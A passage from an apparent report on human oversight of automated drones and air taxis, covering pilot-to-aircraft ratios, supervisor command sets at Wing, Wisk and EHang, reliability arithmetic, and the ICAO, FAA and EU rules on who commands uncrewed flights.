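| 5 | 0.001% | 36 seconds | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.019% | 11 minutes | 1.9% |
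| 30 | 0.043% | 26 minutes | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.46% | 4.6 hours | 9.4% |

The frequency with which two drones have problems at the same time grows roughly with the square of the number of drones, because any pair can overlap. Going from 5 drones to 30 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 435, which makes overlaps about 43 times as frequent.

Even so, a pilot supervising 30 drones is free to help about 97% of the time when one needs her. If she could save half the failing flights when problems never overlapped, overlaps would reduce that share to a little under 49%, even on the pessimistic assumption that she saves neither drone when two need her at once. With 100 drones, the share would fall to about 45%. If independent problems were the only concern, a company could reasonably give one pilot 30 drones.

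The drones share the same weather, radio network, software and pilot's station, so one problem can affect them all. One of Hobbs's pilots was in a control station that lost mains power, and the crew lost the link to all their aircraft at once. A gust front, a failed mobile network or a bad software update could similarly disrupt a whole delivery fleet.

If something affects all of a pilot's drones for three minutes once every 100 hours, the share of time when two or more need help rises by 0.05 percentage points. The total is then about 50 times the figure in the table for a pilot with 5 drones, and about double for a pilot with 30. But the pilot with 30 drones would have all of them needing help at once. At 20 seconds each, helping them would take her ten minutes, longer than the three minutes the problem lasts.

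More pilots won't necessarily solve this. If several pilots share a large fleet, one can help when another is busy, which makes independent problems easier to handle. But a storm over Dallas keeps all of them busy at once. The FAA certificate requires that a failure in one drone not interfere with the others. This rule is useful against failures that spread, but it doesn't address wind that affects many drones at the same time.

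A problem that affects the whole fleet needs a response from the aircraft themselves or one command that works for all of them. Wing's "pause" is such a command, although it doesn't help drones already in the air. A command to land the whole fleet would let a pilot act much faster, but using it by mistake could bring down 30 working drones in streets and gardens.

### What she is in command of

Wing calls these people pilots in command. To command a flight in practice, a pilot has to know that something is wrong, have an order that would help, and have time to give it. A Wing pilot meets these conditions for bad weather and some conflicts with other traffic, but not for a failing motor or a power line.

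Blanks compares Wing's operations centre to an air traffic control centre. The two are similar, but an air traffic controller can watch many aircraft partly because each one has its own pilot, who can refuse an instruction or deal with a fire. On Wing's aircraft, software takes the place of that pilot. The person in the operations centre commands the delivery service as a whole, much as an airport manager can close a runway, but has very little command of a particular flight.

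Operators say this is how it should be. Blanks says individual flights don't need human interaction, which frees the pilots to oversee large areas and many drones. Adams and colleagues write that systems like Wing's respond to unexpected events "predictably, rapidly, and without the need for human intervention". On this view, giving pilots manual control would add a risk of crashes without making flights safer.

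The break-even formula partly supports the operators. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot with two commands saves only 5% of the flights that the automation would lose, but loses just one good flight in 10 million because she can do so little. Her break-even failure rate is about 1 in 500,000, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for the more powerful pilot on the loop in the earlier example. As automation improves, the pilot with two commands therefore continues to make flights safer long after the more powerful pilot has begun to make them less safe.

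The pilot with two commands saves few drones, though. If the automation fails once in 5,000 flights, she saves one drone in every 100,000 flights. The more powerful pilot saves five more drones than she loses over the same number of flights, which makes her the better choice. If the automation fails once in 50,000 flights, the more powerful pilot saves one drone and loses five in every 100,000 flights, while the pilot with two commands saves one in every million and loses almost none.

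The operators' reply is therefore right if their automation is as reliable as they believe. To show that it is, a company would have to publish its total flights, crashes, forced landings and every occasion when a pilot stepped in. A record of calm pilots with normal workloads can't show that the automation is reliable, because a pilot can be comfortable while her wind display shows 22 knots.

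## Passenger aircraft supervised from the ground

EHang, in China, and Wisk, in California, want to carry passengers in aircraft with no pilot on board, overseen by people on the ground. EHang builds the EH216-S, which has two seats and 16 rotors. Wisk is testing a four-passenger aircraft called Generation 6, or Gen 6. Both are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically.

Ground supervision is harder to get right when the aircraft carries passengers. The remote pilot of a damaged cargo aircraft can deliberately crash it in an empty field, but the supervisor of a damaged air taxi has to bring it down in a way that the passengers survive.

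### Where the two aircraft stand

EHang is much further along. Wu (吴, 2026) reports in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* that the EH216-S and its operators hold all four main Chinese approvals, which cover design, production, airworthiness and flight operations. The company still can't sell tickets to the public. In July 2026, people could book a trial flight at EHang's centre in a park in Hefei, but the authorities hadn't approved commercial service there.

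That approval was delayed after a light sport aircraft with a pilot on board had a serious accident in late June. In Unmanned Airspace's *EHang Q2 2026 results*, EHang's founder, Huazhi Hu, calls the delay a temporary adjustment. In late November, regular paid service was still coming more slowly than the company had hoped, according to *EHang Aktie*, an article on a German investor site. The EH216-S was not involved in the accident, so the delay is not evidence against it.

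EHang says its EH216 series has made nearly 100,000 safe flights in 23 countries. The two certified operators had made just over 1,700 of these by November 2025, according to a company figure quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. EHang started internal trials of its first route between two places only in 2026, so most of the operators' earlier flights probably returned to where they began.

A count of safe flights doesn't include the unsafe ones. If EHang has made 100,000 flights with no losses and no human rescues, it can be 95% confident that its automation loses fewer than one flight in about 33,000. To show with the same confidence that it matches NASA's airline figure of one accident per 629,000 flights, EHang would need about 1.9 million flights without an accident. EHang says that one aircraft can now make 12 to 15 flights a day. At 12 a day each, a fleet of 100 would need more than four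 years to make that many flights.

Wisk has applied for a US type certificate, which would approve the design, but doesn't hold one. Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026) reports that the aircraft took off vertically, hovered and performed some stabilised manoeuvres. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reports that tests at a new landing pad in Hollister, California, will run into early 2028. A helicopter with a pilot on board will fly first, then the Gen 6 will hover before moving on to harder manoeuvres. The FAA published draft standards for such landing sites in October 2026, but postponed guidance on aircraft without a pilot on board until it has done more research.

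Archer, which is developing air taxis with a pilot on board, expects to complete its purchase of Wisk from Boeing by the end of 2026.

### What a Wisk supervisor can do

Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), written with Wisk, describes a planned service in which a "multi-vehicle supervisor" in an operations centre watches up to three aircraft but "will not function as a remote pilot". Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* adds that the supervisor has no stick or pedals. The supervisor can send an aircraft to another landing site, redirect it when air traffic control asks, or order an immediate precautionary landing, and the aircraft carries out the command by itself.

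| Task | What the aircraft does | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Staying stable | Makes every correction | Nothing |
| Following the route | Flies an approved plan | Start the flight, or pick another option from the route database |
| Handling a failure | Begins an emergency procedure and may choose the landing site | Override it while the control link works |
| Flying without a link | Tries to regain the link and continues on its last clearance | Contact air traffic control by other means |

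In this report's terms, the supervisor is on the loop for the route and emergencies, and out of the loop for stability. Boeing's term for out of the loop is "human-over-the-loop", meaning that no human can intervene.

The plan is inconsistent about whether the supervisor can intervene when an aircraft manoeuvres to avoid another. One passage allows this, but another puts her "over-the-loop" for avoidance manoeuvres, which by Boeing's definition means that she can't intervene. The designers will have to choose, and for a collision seconds away, the timing argument for ACAS Xu favours leaving her out.

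When the link fails, the aircraft also sets its transponder to a code that tells controllers the link is lost. Continuing to the destination makes more sense for an electric air taxi than returning to base, as many military aircraft do, because it has little energy for detours and its landing pad is already reserved. But losing the link also removes any help the supervisor could have given, which a pilot on board could still provide. Boeing therefore assumes that the aircraft must be able to finish the flight safely alone.

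*Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous Flight* (Weitering, 2026) reports that Wisk considers one supervisor for three aircraft essential to an affordable service. Boeing treats three as the maximum and would allow only one or two aircraft per supervisor if human factors studies or the regulator required it. In July 2026, Wisk and NASA simulated the one-to-three ratio on routes between two airfields near San Francisco. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the supervisors talked to air traffic controllers in routine flight and contingencies while researchers measured response times, delays, awareness and workload. The announcement gave no results.

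If one aircraft has an emergency, colleagues may take over the supervisor's other two. That frees her attention, but it requires two handovers during the emergency, and a new supervisor could misread an aircraft as the incoming crew did at Grand Forks. A three-command interface should make this mistake less likely, though the new supervisor still has to know where each aircraft is going and why.

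Much less is public about EHang's supervisors. The EH216-S flies a planned route by itself while staff on the ground monitor it. EHang says it is using its new route to test dispatching several aircraft and responding to contingencies. The company's 2026 results cover certificates, flights and revenue, but not which commands its staff can send, how many aircraft each person watches, or what the aircraft does if the link fails. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the flight record reflects reliable automation or frequent help from the ground.

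### The case for a short list of commands

Wisk argues that aircraft should handle frequent and urgent tasks, leaving people with rarer and more complex ones. It also wants the automation to behave predictably. A short list of commands serves both aims, because engineers can check every option in advance. They can survey a landing site and test a route for terrain, obstacles and battery use months before a supervisor picks either under pressure.

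Several of the earlier crashes couldn't have happened in the same way with such a list, because there would have been no engine-cut key on WK050, no fuel lever at Nogales and no second controller near Coventry.

A short list doesn't prevent wrong choices, as the Grand Forks crash showed. A Wisk supervisor could order an unnecessary immediate landing, or divert an aircraft to a pad that it barely has enough charge to reach. Software could hide pads that are out of reach. Checking whether an immediate landing is necessary would be harder to automate, since the supervisor may have information that isn't available to the aircraft's systems.

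Some errors would also move to other people, such as those who build the route database. A wrongly entered crane or power line would endanger every flight on that route until somebody found the mistake. Such errors are easier to catch than a slip of the hand, because there is time for a second person to check the work.

*The Wisk Aero Generation 6 eVTOL Has No Interior Controls* (Hemsworth, 2025) includes the plausible claim that ground supervision reduces human error. Neither company has published a count that would show whether it removes *most* pilot error. Wisk points out that computers already perform about 93% of the functions on an airliner. That figure is weak evidence about safety, because the other 7% could include the decisions that matter most.

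### What the pilots' unions think would be lost

BALPA objects to pilotless passenger aircraft on the grounds that pilots deal with unexpected events. The objection also applies to Wisk's design, because a list of approved commands contains only what somebody thought of beforehand. A supervisor could notice that none of the commands fits the situation and still be unable to do anything else.

The best-known example is the landing on the Hudson River in New York in January 2009. Birds had stopped both engines of an airliner shortly after take-off. The controller offered runways at two airports, which were in effect the approved options, but the captain judged that he couldn't reach either and landed on the river instead. Everybody survived.

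Wisk can fairly answer that Boeing's plan requires safe landing options along the whole route, and that the aircraft continuously calculates which ones it can reach. An air taxi at 2,000 feet with several surveyed sites nearby has less need to land on a river. This answer is weaker if the sites become unusable, for example because a crowd has gathered on one and smoke covers another. A pilot on board might see an empty car park and land there. The supervisor could order an immediate landing, but she would have to rely on the aircraft to find the car park.

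Pilots sometimes face malfunctions for which they have no procedure. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, cites an FAA working group's study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases, or about a quarter of all the incidents, there was no checklist or procedure for the malfunction.

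This supports the unions, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of rescues need a pilot's full freedom. A crew without a checklist may simply turn back and land, which a Wisk supervisor can also order. The study also covers only successful rescues in aircraft built for a crew.

*The Role of Resilience in Advanced Air Mobility* (Henneberry, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to improvise among the things remote supervisors will need. It is an academic paper, and it is theoretical because large-scale operations don't exist yet. If the paper is right, supervisors would need to improvise through an interface that mostly prevents it. Wisk hasn't decided whether supervisors need a background as pilots or controllers, and has tested its interface on both pilots and non-pilots.

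To improvise, a pilot also needs an aircraft that still responds to commands. Neogi and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic fault in the computer that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft. It is unclear what even a pilot on board could do about that.

### How reliable the aircraft would have to be

The break-even calculation can also compare a pilot on board with a supervisor. The pilot on board saves extra flights by improvising but loses extra flights by mistake. By NASA's figures, human error contributes to one airline accident in about 786,000 flights, or 1.3 per million. Suppose that a short list of commands would prevent all of these accidents, which is generous to Wisk, and that a pilot on board would save an extra 40% of the flights that the automation would otherwise lose, which is an invented figure. The two effects then balance when the automation fails about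 3.2 times per million flights, or once in 314,000. If it fails more often than that, the pilot on board is safer.

Airliners have two pilots and have been refined for decades, so a single pilot in a new kind of air taxi would probably make serious mistakes more often. If those mistakes caused 10 accidents per million flights, the automation would need to fail less than once in 40,000 flights for the supervisor to be the better choice. EHang's 100,000 flights are not quite enough to establish that rate, because even the most favourable reading of them supports only one failure in 33,000.

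### What NASA's researchers think is missing

Neogi and colleagues think nobody yet knows enough to predict what happens when the pilot's role changes, but they don't argue that passenger aircraft must always have a pilot on board. The first gap they identify is the shortage of data on how airline pilots keep ordinary flights safe, a subject that one of them, Jon Holbrook, has studied with his team.

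Another gap concerns how doing one task helps a person do another. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who has been controlling a process knows its present state. If engineers give navigation to the computer because computers do it better, the pilot may lack knowledge she needs for her remaining tasks. The researchers add that the old Fitts report called people poor *passive* monitors, which is a narrower criticism than calling them poor monitors. Giving a supervisor something useful to do might therefore keep her more alert than asking her only to watch.

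They also want engineers and specialists in human behaviour to study people and machines together, since each changes how the other performs. Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State illustrated why with a computer model of a small delivery service. The model simulated 60 flights and included a failing battery in one vehicle. None of the ways of dividing the monitoring caught the problem perfectly. Results depended on who had which information and when they checked it, and the simulated workers put off checking when they were busy. The researchers note that in real work, a skipped check usually goes unnoticed if nothing was wrong.

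Until somebody describes the human contribution to safety, they conclude, there is no way to predict the effect of changing it.

### Showing that nothing was lost

The recommendations in their paper suggest how a test for developers could work, though the paper doesn't set out a single one. A developer would start by recording what pilots do on similar flights, including the uneventful ones. Wisk could do this at Hollister, where a pilot will fly a helicopter to the pad before the Gen 6 uses it. If the pilot delays a landing because of a gust or moves away from a bird, Wisk should record it.

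For each such action, the developer would then state whether the aircraft, the supervisor, or nobody performs it in the new design. Neogi and colleagues warn that a safety analysis may not be able to count on the supervisor to act when she has too little time or awareness of the situation, or when her skills have faded. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators asked the committees that write safety-assessment standards to examine more closely what designers assume about crews' reactions.

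The analysis also has to cover commands that are individually safe but dangerous in combination. For example, a supervisor might divert an aircraft just as it automatically begins an emergency landing. There could also be a gap in which the supervisor and the aircraft's control system each wait for the other to act. Researchers at MIT have extended an existing hazard analysis method to search systematically for such overlaps and gaps in authority. The extended method can examine far more combinations than a group of engineers could list from memory, but it covers only the parts of the system included in the model.

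Trials with people should come next. The fairest would give the same failures to pilots on board a simulated air taxi and to supervisors watching three, then compare how many flights each group saves and loses. An independent team should choose some of the failures and keep them secret from the aircraft's designers. Otherwise, the tests will omit the same failures that the designers overlooked when they chose the supervisor's commands. The July simulation measured workload and response times, which are useful, but a supervisor can respond quickly and still lack the command that would help.

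Real flights could then begin with a safety pilot on board. In September 2026, an autonomous Cessna belonging to Joby, another air taxi developer, crossed the United States in stages under supervision from the ground. New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* reports that the pilot on board, whom the FAA required, never touched the controls. One crossing is far too little to measure reliability, but thousands of such flights would be informative, especially if the pilots recorded every time they wanted to step in. Engineers could simulate what would have happened with only the ground supervisor's commands.

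Neogi and colleagues suggest that the first flights without a pilot on board do work such as fighting wildfires or bringing relief after hurricanes, where the benefit to the people at risk could justify the danger. They accept that introducing these systems will add some risk, and that no analysis will find every hazard in advance. A developer can therefore show that the aircraft and its supervisor do the things pilots are known to do, but evidence about things nobody has thought of can come only from service. The developer should decide before service begins which near misses would put a pilot back on board.

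## Who is in command under the rules

An aviation authority has to approve unmanned aircraft before they can carry parcels or passengers. Authorities wrote most of their rules for a pilot who sat in the aircraft, commanded it and was responsible for the result. When no pilot is on board, they have to decide how much of that job one person must still hold and how much can go to software or a company.

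ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets international standards that its member states are expected to write into national law. The FAA, which regulates flying in the United States, has a rule in force for small drones, Part 107, and has proposed another, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The European Union's common drone rules, adopted in 2019 as Regulation 2019/947, divide flights into "open" (low-risk), "specific" (medium-risk) and "certified" (high-risk) categories.

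| Question | ICAO standards | US Part 107 | US Part 108 (proposed) | EU, specific category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a named person command each flight? | Yes | Yes | No, a supervisor is responsible for the whole operation | Yes, unless the flight is autonomous |
| Must that person be able to intervene? | Yes | Yes | A flight coordinator can, if the company has assigned one | Yes, unless the flight is autonomous |
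| How many aircraft may one person control? | One, by the assumption of 2015 | One, unless the FAA waives the limit | No fixed number | One in the standard scenarios, otherwise as authorised |
| What must the person know? | Enough for a remote pilot licence | Enough to pass a written test | Whatever the company's training covers | A list of skills in the regulation, plus any in the authorisation |
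| Who answers for a crash? | The commander and the operator | Mainly the commander | Mainly the company | The operator and the remote pilot, each for their own duties |

### One pilot for each aircraft

In a 2015 paper for ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft, Shively, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that each aircraft would have a person in command and that no person would command more than one aircraft. This was a sensible starting point because it let the panel reuse most of the existing law. ICAO's rules of the air make the pilot in command responsible for the flight "whether manipulating the controls or not", and allow her to break those rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary.

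ICAO has since built a set of standards on this basis. According to Unmanned Airspace, those in place cover remote pilot licensing, airworthiness, safety management and operator approval. The operator standards, in Part IV of Annex 6, set out what a company needs for an operator certificate, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. ICAO's definitions still include a commander, the remote pilot whom the operator designates to be in command and makes responsible for the safe conduct of the flight.

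ICAO's Council adopted Part IV on 18 March 2024. It became effective that July, after the period for states to reject it had ended, and will apply from 26 November 2026, according to *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations*, a description by standart.aero, a company that sells copies. From that date, states are expected to comply or tell ICAO where their own rules differ, though some will probably be late.

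Part IV covers only international flights in controlled airspace and at controlled aerodromes, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*. It therefore matters for a large cargo aircraft crossing a border but hardly at all for a drone carrying groceries across Dallas. ICAO's public account of Part IV does not mention a limit on the number of aircraft per pilot.

ICAO has settled who is in command, and when it adopted Part IV it announced that the basic building blocks for international flights were in place. But it is still finishing the standards for how unmanned aircraft detect and avoid other aircraft, and those for control links, air traffic management and interception. A fighter pilot intercepting a stray airliner signals to it by rocking the wings, which a remote pilot may have no way of seeing.

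The FAA started from the same position in its 2013 roadmap for bringing unmanned aircraft into American airspace. It assumed that every aircraft had a pilot in command, that each pilot controlled only one aircraft, and that there would be no autonomous operations. The ban on autonomy required only that, in normal operations, the pilot have full control or the authority to override the automation, so a pilot on the loop satisfied it.

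Part 107, which took effect in 2016, made these assumptions law for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). Every flight needs a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it and has final authority over it. She may command only one aircraft at a time, and must be able to direct it well enough to keep it within the rules. She must also make sure that it won't be an undue hazard if she loses control of it for any reason, so she has to think about the lost-link procedure before take-off.

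The rules give less attention to the commander's competence. She has to be at least 16 and pass a multiple-choice test on subjects such as airspace, weather and emergency procedures, but no examiner watches her fly. The certificate is evidence that she knows the rules, but not that she could have done what the external pilot did at Lydd.

The FAA can waive several of these requirements, including the requirement to keep the drone in sight and the limit of one aircraft per pilot, which it waived for Wing. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the American drone industry's association, AUVSI, argues that relying on case-by-case waivers and exemptions has kept the industry from growing. This system has also left one pilot per aircraft as the written rule, while the largest delivery companies operate under exceptions to it.

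### From the pilot to the company

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, published on 7 August 2025, proposes a new Part 108 so that routine flights that nobody on the ground can see would no longer rely on exceptions. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, a law firm's summary, says the rule would mainly cover flights at or below 400 feet, from sites with controlled access, over FAA-approved areas.

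A company would need either a permit or a certificate. According to its fact sheet, the FAA could issue permits promptly for jobs such as package delivery, surveying and crop spraying. Certificates are for riskier operations, with larger, faster or more numerous aircraft. The FAA would review the plans for these operations thoroughly, and the company would have to run a training programme and a safety management system, which is a standing process for finding and dealing with hazards.

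Neither route requires anyone to hold a remote pilot certificate. Perkins Coie's *FAA Proposes New Rule To Normalize Beyond Visual Line Of Sight Operations* (2025) presents this as the main difference from Part 107 and says an operations supervisor takes over the responsibility. Another law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), calls it a "corporate responsibility model". The company designs its own training, keeps the records, and makes sure its people are qualified and fit for duty.

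DLA Piper notes that the Transportation Security Administration would still assess whether certain staff are a security threat. The company would judge their competence, such as whether they can manage a drone in a thunderstorm, although the FAA could inspect a certificate holder's training programme.

Dropping the certificate gives up less than it seems to, because the certificate comes from a general written test that doesn't cover how Wing's system behaves, which Wing's pilots need to know. A company that trains people on its own aircraft and retrains them regularly could easily produce more competent supervisors than Part 107 does. But a careless company could produce much worse ones, and Part 107 at least requires it to employ people who have passed the test.

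### When somebody has to be watching

Part 108 has two jobs where Part 107 has one. The operations supervisor is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, and flight coordinators oversee the aircraft in flight. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, quotes the proposal in *Part 108 Explained* as giving the supervisor "final authority" and the coordinator "tactical oversight".

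Commercial UAV News' *How the Drone Industry Is Responding to the BVLOS NPRM* explains that nobody has physical control of the aircraft, but a coordinator monitors the flight and can intervene if something goes wrong. The coordinator chooses a command, such as landing, and the aircraft determines how to carry it out. The FAA calls this kind of control "simplified user interaction". The coordinator is therefore on the loop, in much the same position as a Wing pilot.

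It is less clear when a company must have a coordinator. Crowell & Moring report that companies would designate coordinators "as needed". If a company can decide that some flights need no coordinator, nobody is on the loop for those flights unless the supervisor is watching. The FAA's fact sheet adds to the uncertainty because it describes both positions under a heading about certified operators and does not list the requirements for permit holders there.

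Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that experts found the proposal's distinctions about oversight inconsistent in places. A single supervisor could oversee a whole fleet under certain conditions, such as when the system has passed a particular validation check or when there is a designated coordinator. These safeguards are very different, because a validation check provides evidence before the flight of how often the automation fails, while a coordinator might rescue the flight after the automation has failed.

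The proposal limits the number of active aircraft per company, not per coordinator. A package delivery permit would cover up to 100 and a surveying permit up to 25, and DLA Piper lists the limits by type of permit. Pilot Institute says one coordinator may monitor several drones, and FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case. That seems better than a fixed ratio of drones to coordinators, since 76 drones that fly themselves can be less work than four that need instructions, but it depends on the FAA asking for the right evidence.

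Leaving the coordinator out would matter less if the company's automation rarely failed. In the earlier example, a pilot with two commands saved about one aircraft in every 100,000 flights when the automation failed once in 5,000 flights, and about one in every million flights when it failed once in 50,000. So "as needed" could be a reasonable standard for very reliable aircraft, provided someone other than the company checks the failure rate.

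The FAA had not published the final Part 108 rule by 3 December 2026, when AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing it. The office had received it on 10 July, as *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) also reported. The legal deadline is 7 December, 16 months after the proposal. The FAA had already missed an earlier deadline, set by a presidential order of June 2025 that allowed 240 days. That deadline was 1 February 2026 if the days are counted from the order, as in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, or 2 April if they are counted from the proposal, as DLA Piper does.

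The final rule may not differ much from the proposal. In July 2026 Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the transport department, told a drone industry event that "what's been out in the public is very much what's coming". But he was talking about the rule as a whole, and a change of one or two words could determine whether each flight needs a coordinator.

### Europe's definition of autonomy

The EU regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft flies without the remote pilot being able to intervene, meaning the human is out of the loop. A drone that follows a stored route while a pilot watches and can stop it is automatic rather than autonomous, however advanced it is.

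Under official guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, an aircraft that flies home by itself after losing its link doesn't count as autonomous, even though nobody can intervene. Without this exception, nearly every drone flight could become autonomous at any moment. But the exception also means that a flight can legally count as having a pilot who is able to intervene even if, for ten minutes, nobody can.

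EASA's advice to the public describes autonomy differently, as a drone's ability to cope with unforeseen emergencies without a pilot. A drone with no radio receiver would be autonomous under the regulation even if it couldn't handle an emergency. The legal definition is easier to apply, because an inspector can check whether a command link exists, but the public advice is closer to what makes an autonomous flight safe.

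Automatic flight is legal in all three categories. Autonomous flight is not allowed in the open category, where nobody examines the operator's plans beforehand. It is possible in the specific category, where the operator normally needs an authorisation, and in the certified category.

In the specific category, the operator must designate a remote pilot for each flight. If the flight is autonomous, the operator must instead make sure that someone or something has each of the remote pilot's duties during every phase. Those duties include avoiding crewed aircraft and breaking off a flight that has become dangerous. Neogi and colleagues' recommendations suggest a similar accounting of duties for passenger aircraft. Part 108's "as needed" wording doesn't obviously require one.

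The European regulation also requires a remote pilot in the specific category to have skills that a written test can't measure: managing the flight path and the automation, making decisions, staying aware of the situation, managing workload and, where it applies, handing over control. Several of the crashes described earlier involved failures in these skills. The regulation also allows standard scenarios, in which the operator declares that it meets a fixed set of conditions instead of applying for an authorisation. In these scenarios, the pilot may fly only one aircraft at a time.

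For most other flights in the specific category, the operator uses the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. The operator estimates the danger to people on the ground from the aircraft's size and speed and the number of people below, then estimates the danger of meeting other aircraft, and combines the two into a level from I to VI. The level determines how strong the evidence must be that the operator meets a list of safety objectives. A declaration from the operator may be enough at the lowest level, but an independent body has to verify compliance at the highest.

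Some of the objectives in version 2.5, which JARUS published in 2024, require the crew to have current training, coordinate properly and be fit for duty. Others protect the aircraft from the crew's mistakes. At higher risk levels, the operator has to show that the system keeps the aircraft within safe limits when somebody makes a mistake and can recover from it, and that the displays and controls suit the people using them. An engine-cut key like WK050's, or a lever like the one at Nogales, ought to come up in the review of displays and controls.

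SORA therefore addresses both the rescue rate and the harmful intervention rate, which neither American rule clearly does. But it doesn't estimate either rate, so an operator can meet every objective and still not know whether its crew saves more aircraft than it loses.

### What the pilots' associations object to

Nearly 3,100 people and organisations had commented on Part 108 by October 2025, according to *Part 108*, an article by the American helicopter industry association VAI. The official record in FAA (2025) lists 1,025,014 comments, but that figure may include copies of form letters. Jack Daleo of the magazine FLYING reports that AOPA, which represents private pilots and aircraft owners, and the airline pilots' union ALPA were among the groups that feared the rule would put crewed aircraft in more danger. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule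 for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) said that many of the rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

Most of this argument is about who gives way. Many aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position, but some small ones don't. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* explains that a Part 108 drone would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position. A crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast would have to give way to the drone, except near airports and heliports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over densely populated areas.

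That is hard for a crop-spraying pilot to do. From a kilometre away, a drone 1.5 metres wide looks about as wide as a one-millimetre object at arm's length. At a closing speed of 150 knots, the two aircraft cover that kilometre in 13 seconds, and the pilot spends much of that time looking at the crops and power lines.

The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 specifically to ask about this problem. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* quotes AOPA's demand that drones detect and avoid "ALL manned aircraft", including those that broadcast nothing. Drone industry groups preferred to rely on cheap portable transmitters, and some warned that requiring drones to detect silent aircraft would be complex and limit what the drones can do. Amazon's drone division replied that its drones had already detected crewed aircraft and moved out of the way. This is useful evidence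 that the technology can work, but it doesn't show how many aircraft the drones failed to detect.

A coalition that includes AOPA asked the FAA to approve the portable transmitters quickly and to consider paying for them. It also wanted audits of the companies that would supply traffic data to drone operators, and rules against conflicts of interest.

Putting a certificated commander back on each flight wouldn't solve this problem. If a crop sprayer isn't broadcasting its position, a remote pilot in an office can't see it any better than a flight coordinator can, unless the drone carries a camera or radar that detects it. The pilots' associations have a strong case for better sensors, and it would be just as strong if every drone had its own pilot.

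People who fly drones objected more directly to losing the commander. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, published a counter-proposal that would add a second option to Part 108 for low-risk flights, with a certificated remote pilot in command responsible for each flight. The pilot would fly by hand or use a simple pre-programmed route, as for mapping. DroneXL insists that "there must always be a pilot in the loop", although a pilot who only watches a drone follow a mapping route is on the loop.

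Drone pilots have jobs to protect, but their proposal makes sense for the work it describes. A pilot who flies a drone close to a damaged bridge to photograph a crack makes decisions that nobody has automated well. It would be strange to make her give up the controls because the bridge is long enough to put the drone out of sight. The proposal does not justify giving every delivery drone a commander, and the pilots say they would keep the rest of Part 108 largely as it is.

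On responsibility, AUVSI replies that the two new positions create "clear lines of accountability". Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, points out that such flights already take place under waivers and abroad, citing Zipline's medical deliveries in Africa and Canada's new rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. But she also says that Canada introduced new certifications for both pilots and operators, so its rules are poor evidence that these flights don't need certificated pilots.

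The FAA has not yet replied in detail. American agencies normally answer comments in the text that accompanies a final rule.

### What a company can do during a flight

A company can do much of a commander's work before take-off, and often do it better. It can set the wind limit, test the software, arrange the controls and decide who is ready to fly. Many of the decisions behind the earlier crashes were of this kind. The maker of the AR5 decided that a fix for false engine-off commands wasn't critical. A border agency official approved a pilot who had never practised a handover in the air. When these decisions led to problems in flight, the person at the controls had seconds or minutes to deal with them.

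Part 108 would place responsibility where those decisions are made, which is a real advantage over holding the pilot responsible first, as Part 107 does. If the FAA can suspend a company's permit over a confusing display, the company has a reason to fix the display, whereas under Part 107 it may be cheaper to blame the pilot and hire another.

During a flight, a company can act only through its software and staff. Software can carry out any decision the company has already made, such as pausing departures when the wind exceeds a limit. For anything else, the company needs a person who knows what is happening and has the authority to act.

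The proposal may give final authority to someone who knows less about the current flights than the coordinator does. The coordinator sees the aircraft, but the supervisor has the final authority and may be in a meeting. Suppose a coordinator sees smoke drifting towards a nest and wants to halt a service that has 30 drones in the air on five-minute flights. If she has to telephone the supervisor first and the call takes two minutes, 12 more drones take off.

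A sensible company would give her written authority to stop the service without asking. She would then be in command for that decision, whatever her job title. But if the authority exists only in the company's manual, the company can take it away, perhaps after she halts a profitable evening's deliveries because of smoke that proves harmless. A commander under Part 107 gets her authority from the law, so the decision is clearly hers, though she may still lose her job for making it.

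Airlines combine the two kinds of responsibility. A US airline is responsible for its training, maintenance and procedures, and it has a director of operations. Its dispatchers on the ground share responsibility with the captain for planning each flight, and they can delay it. The captain has the final say in the air. Part 108 would keep rough equivalents of the director and the dispatcher but have no equivalent of the captain.

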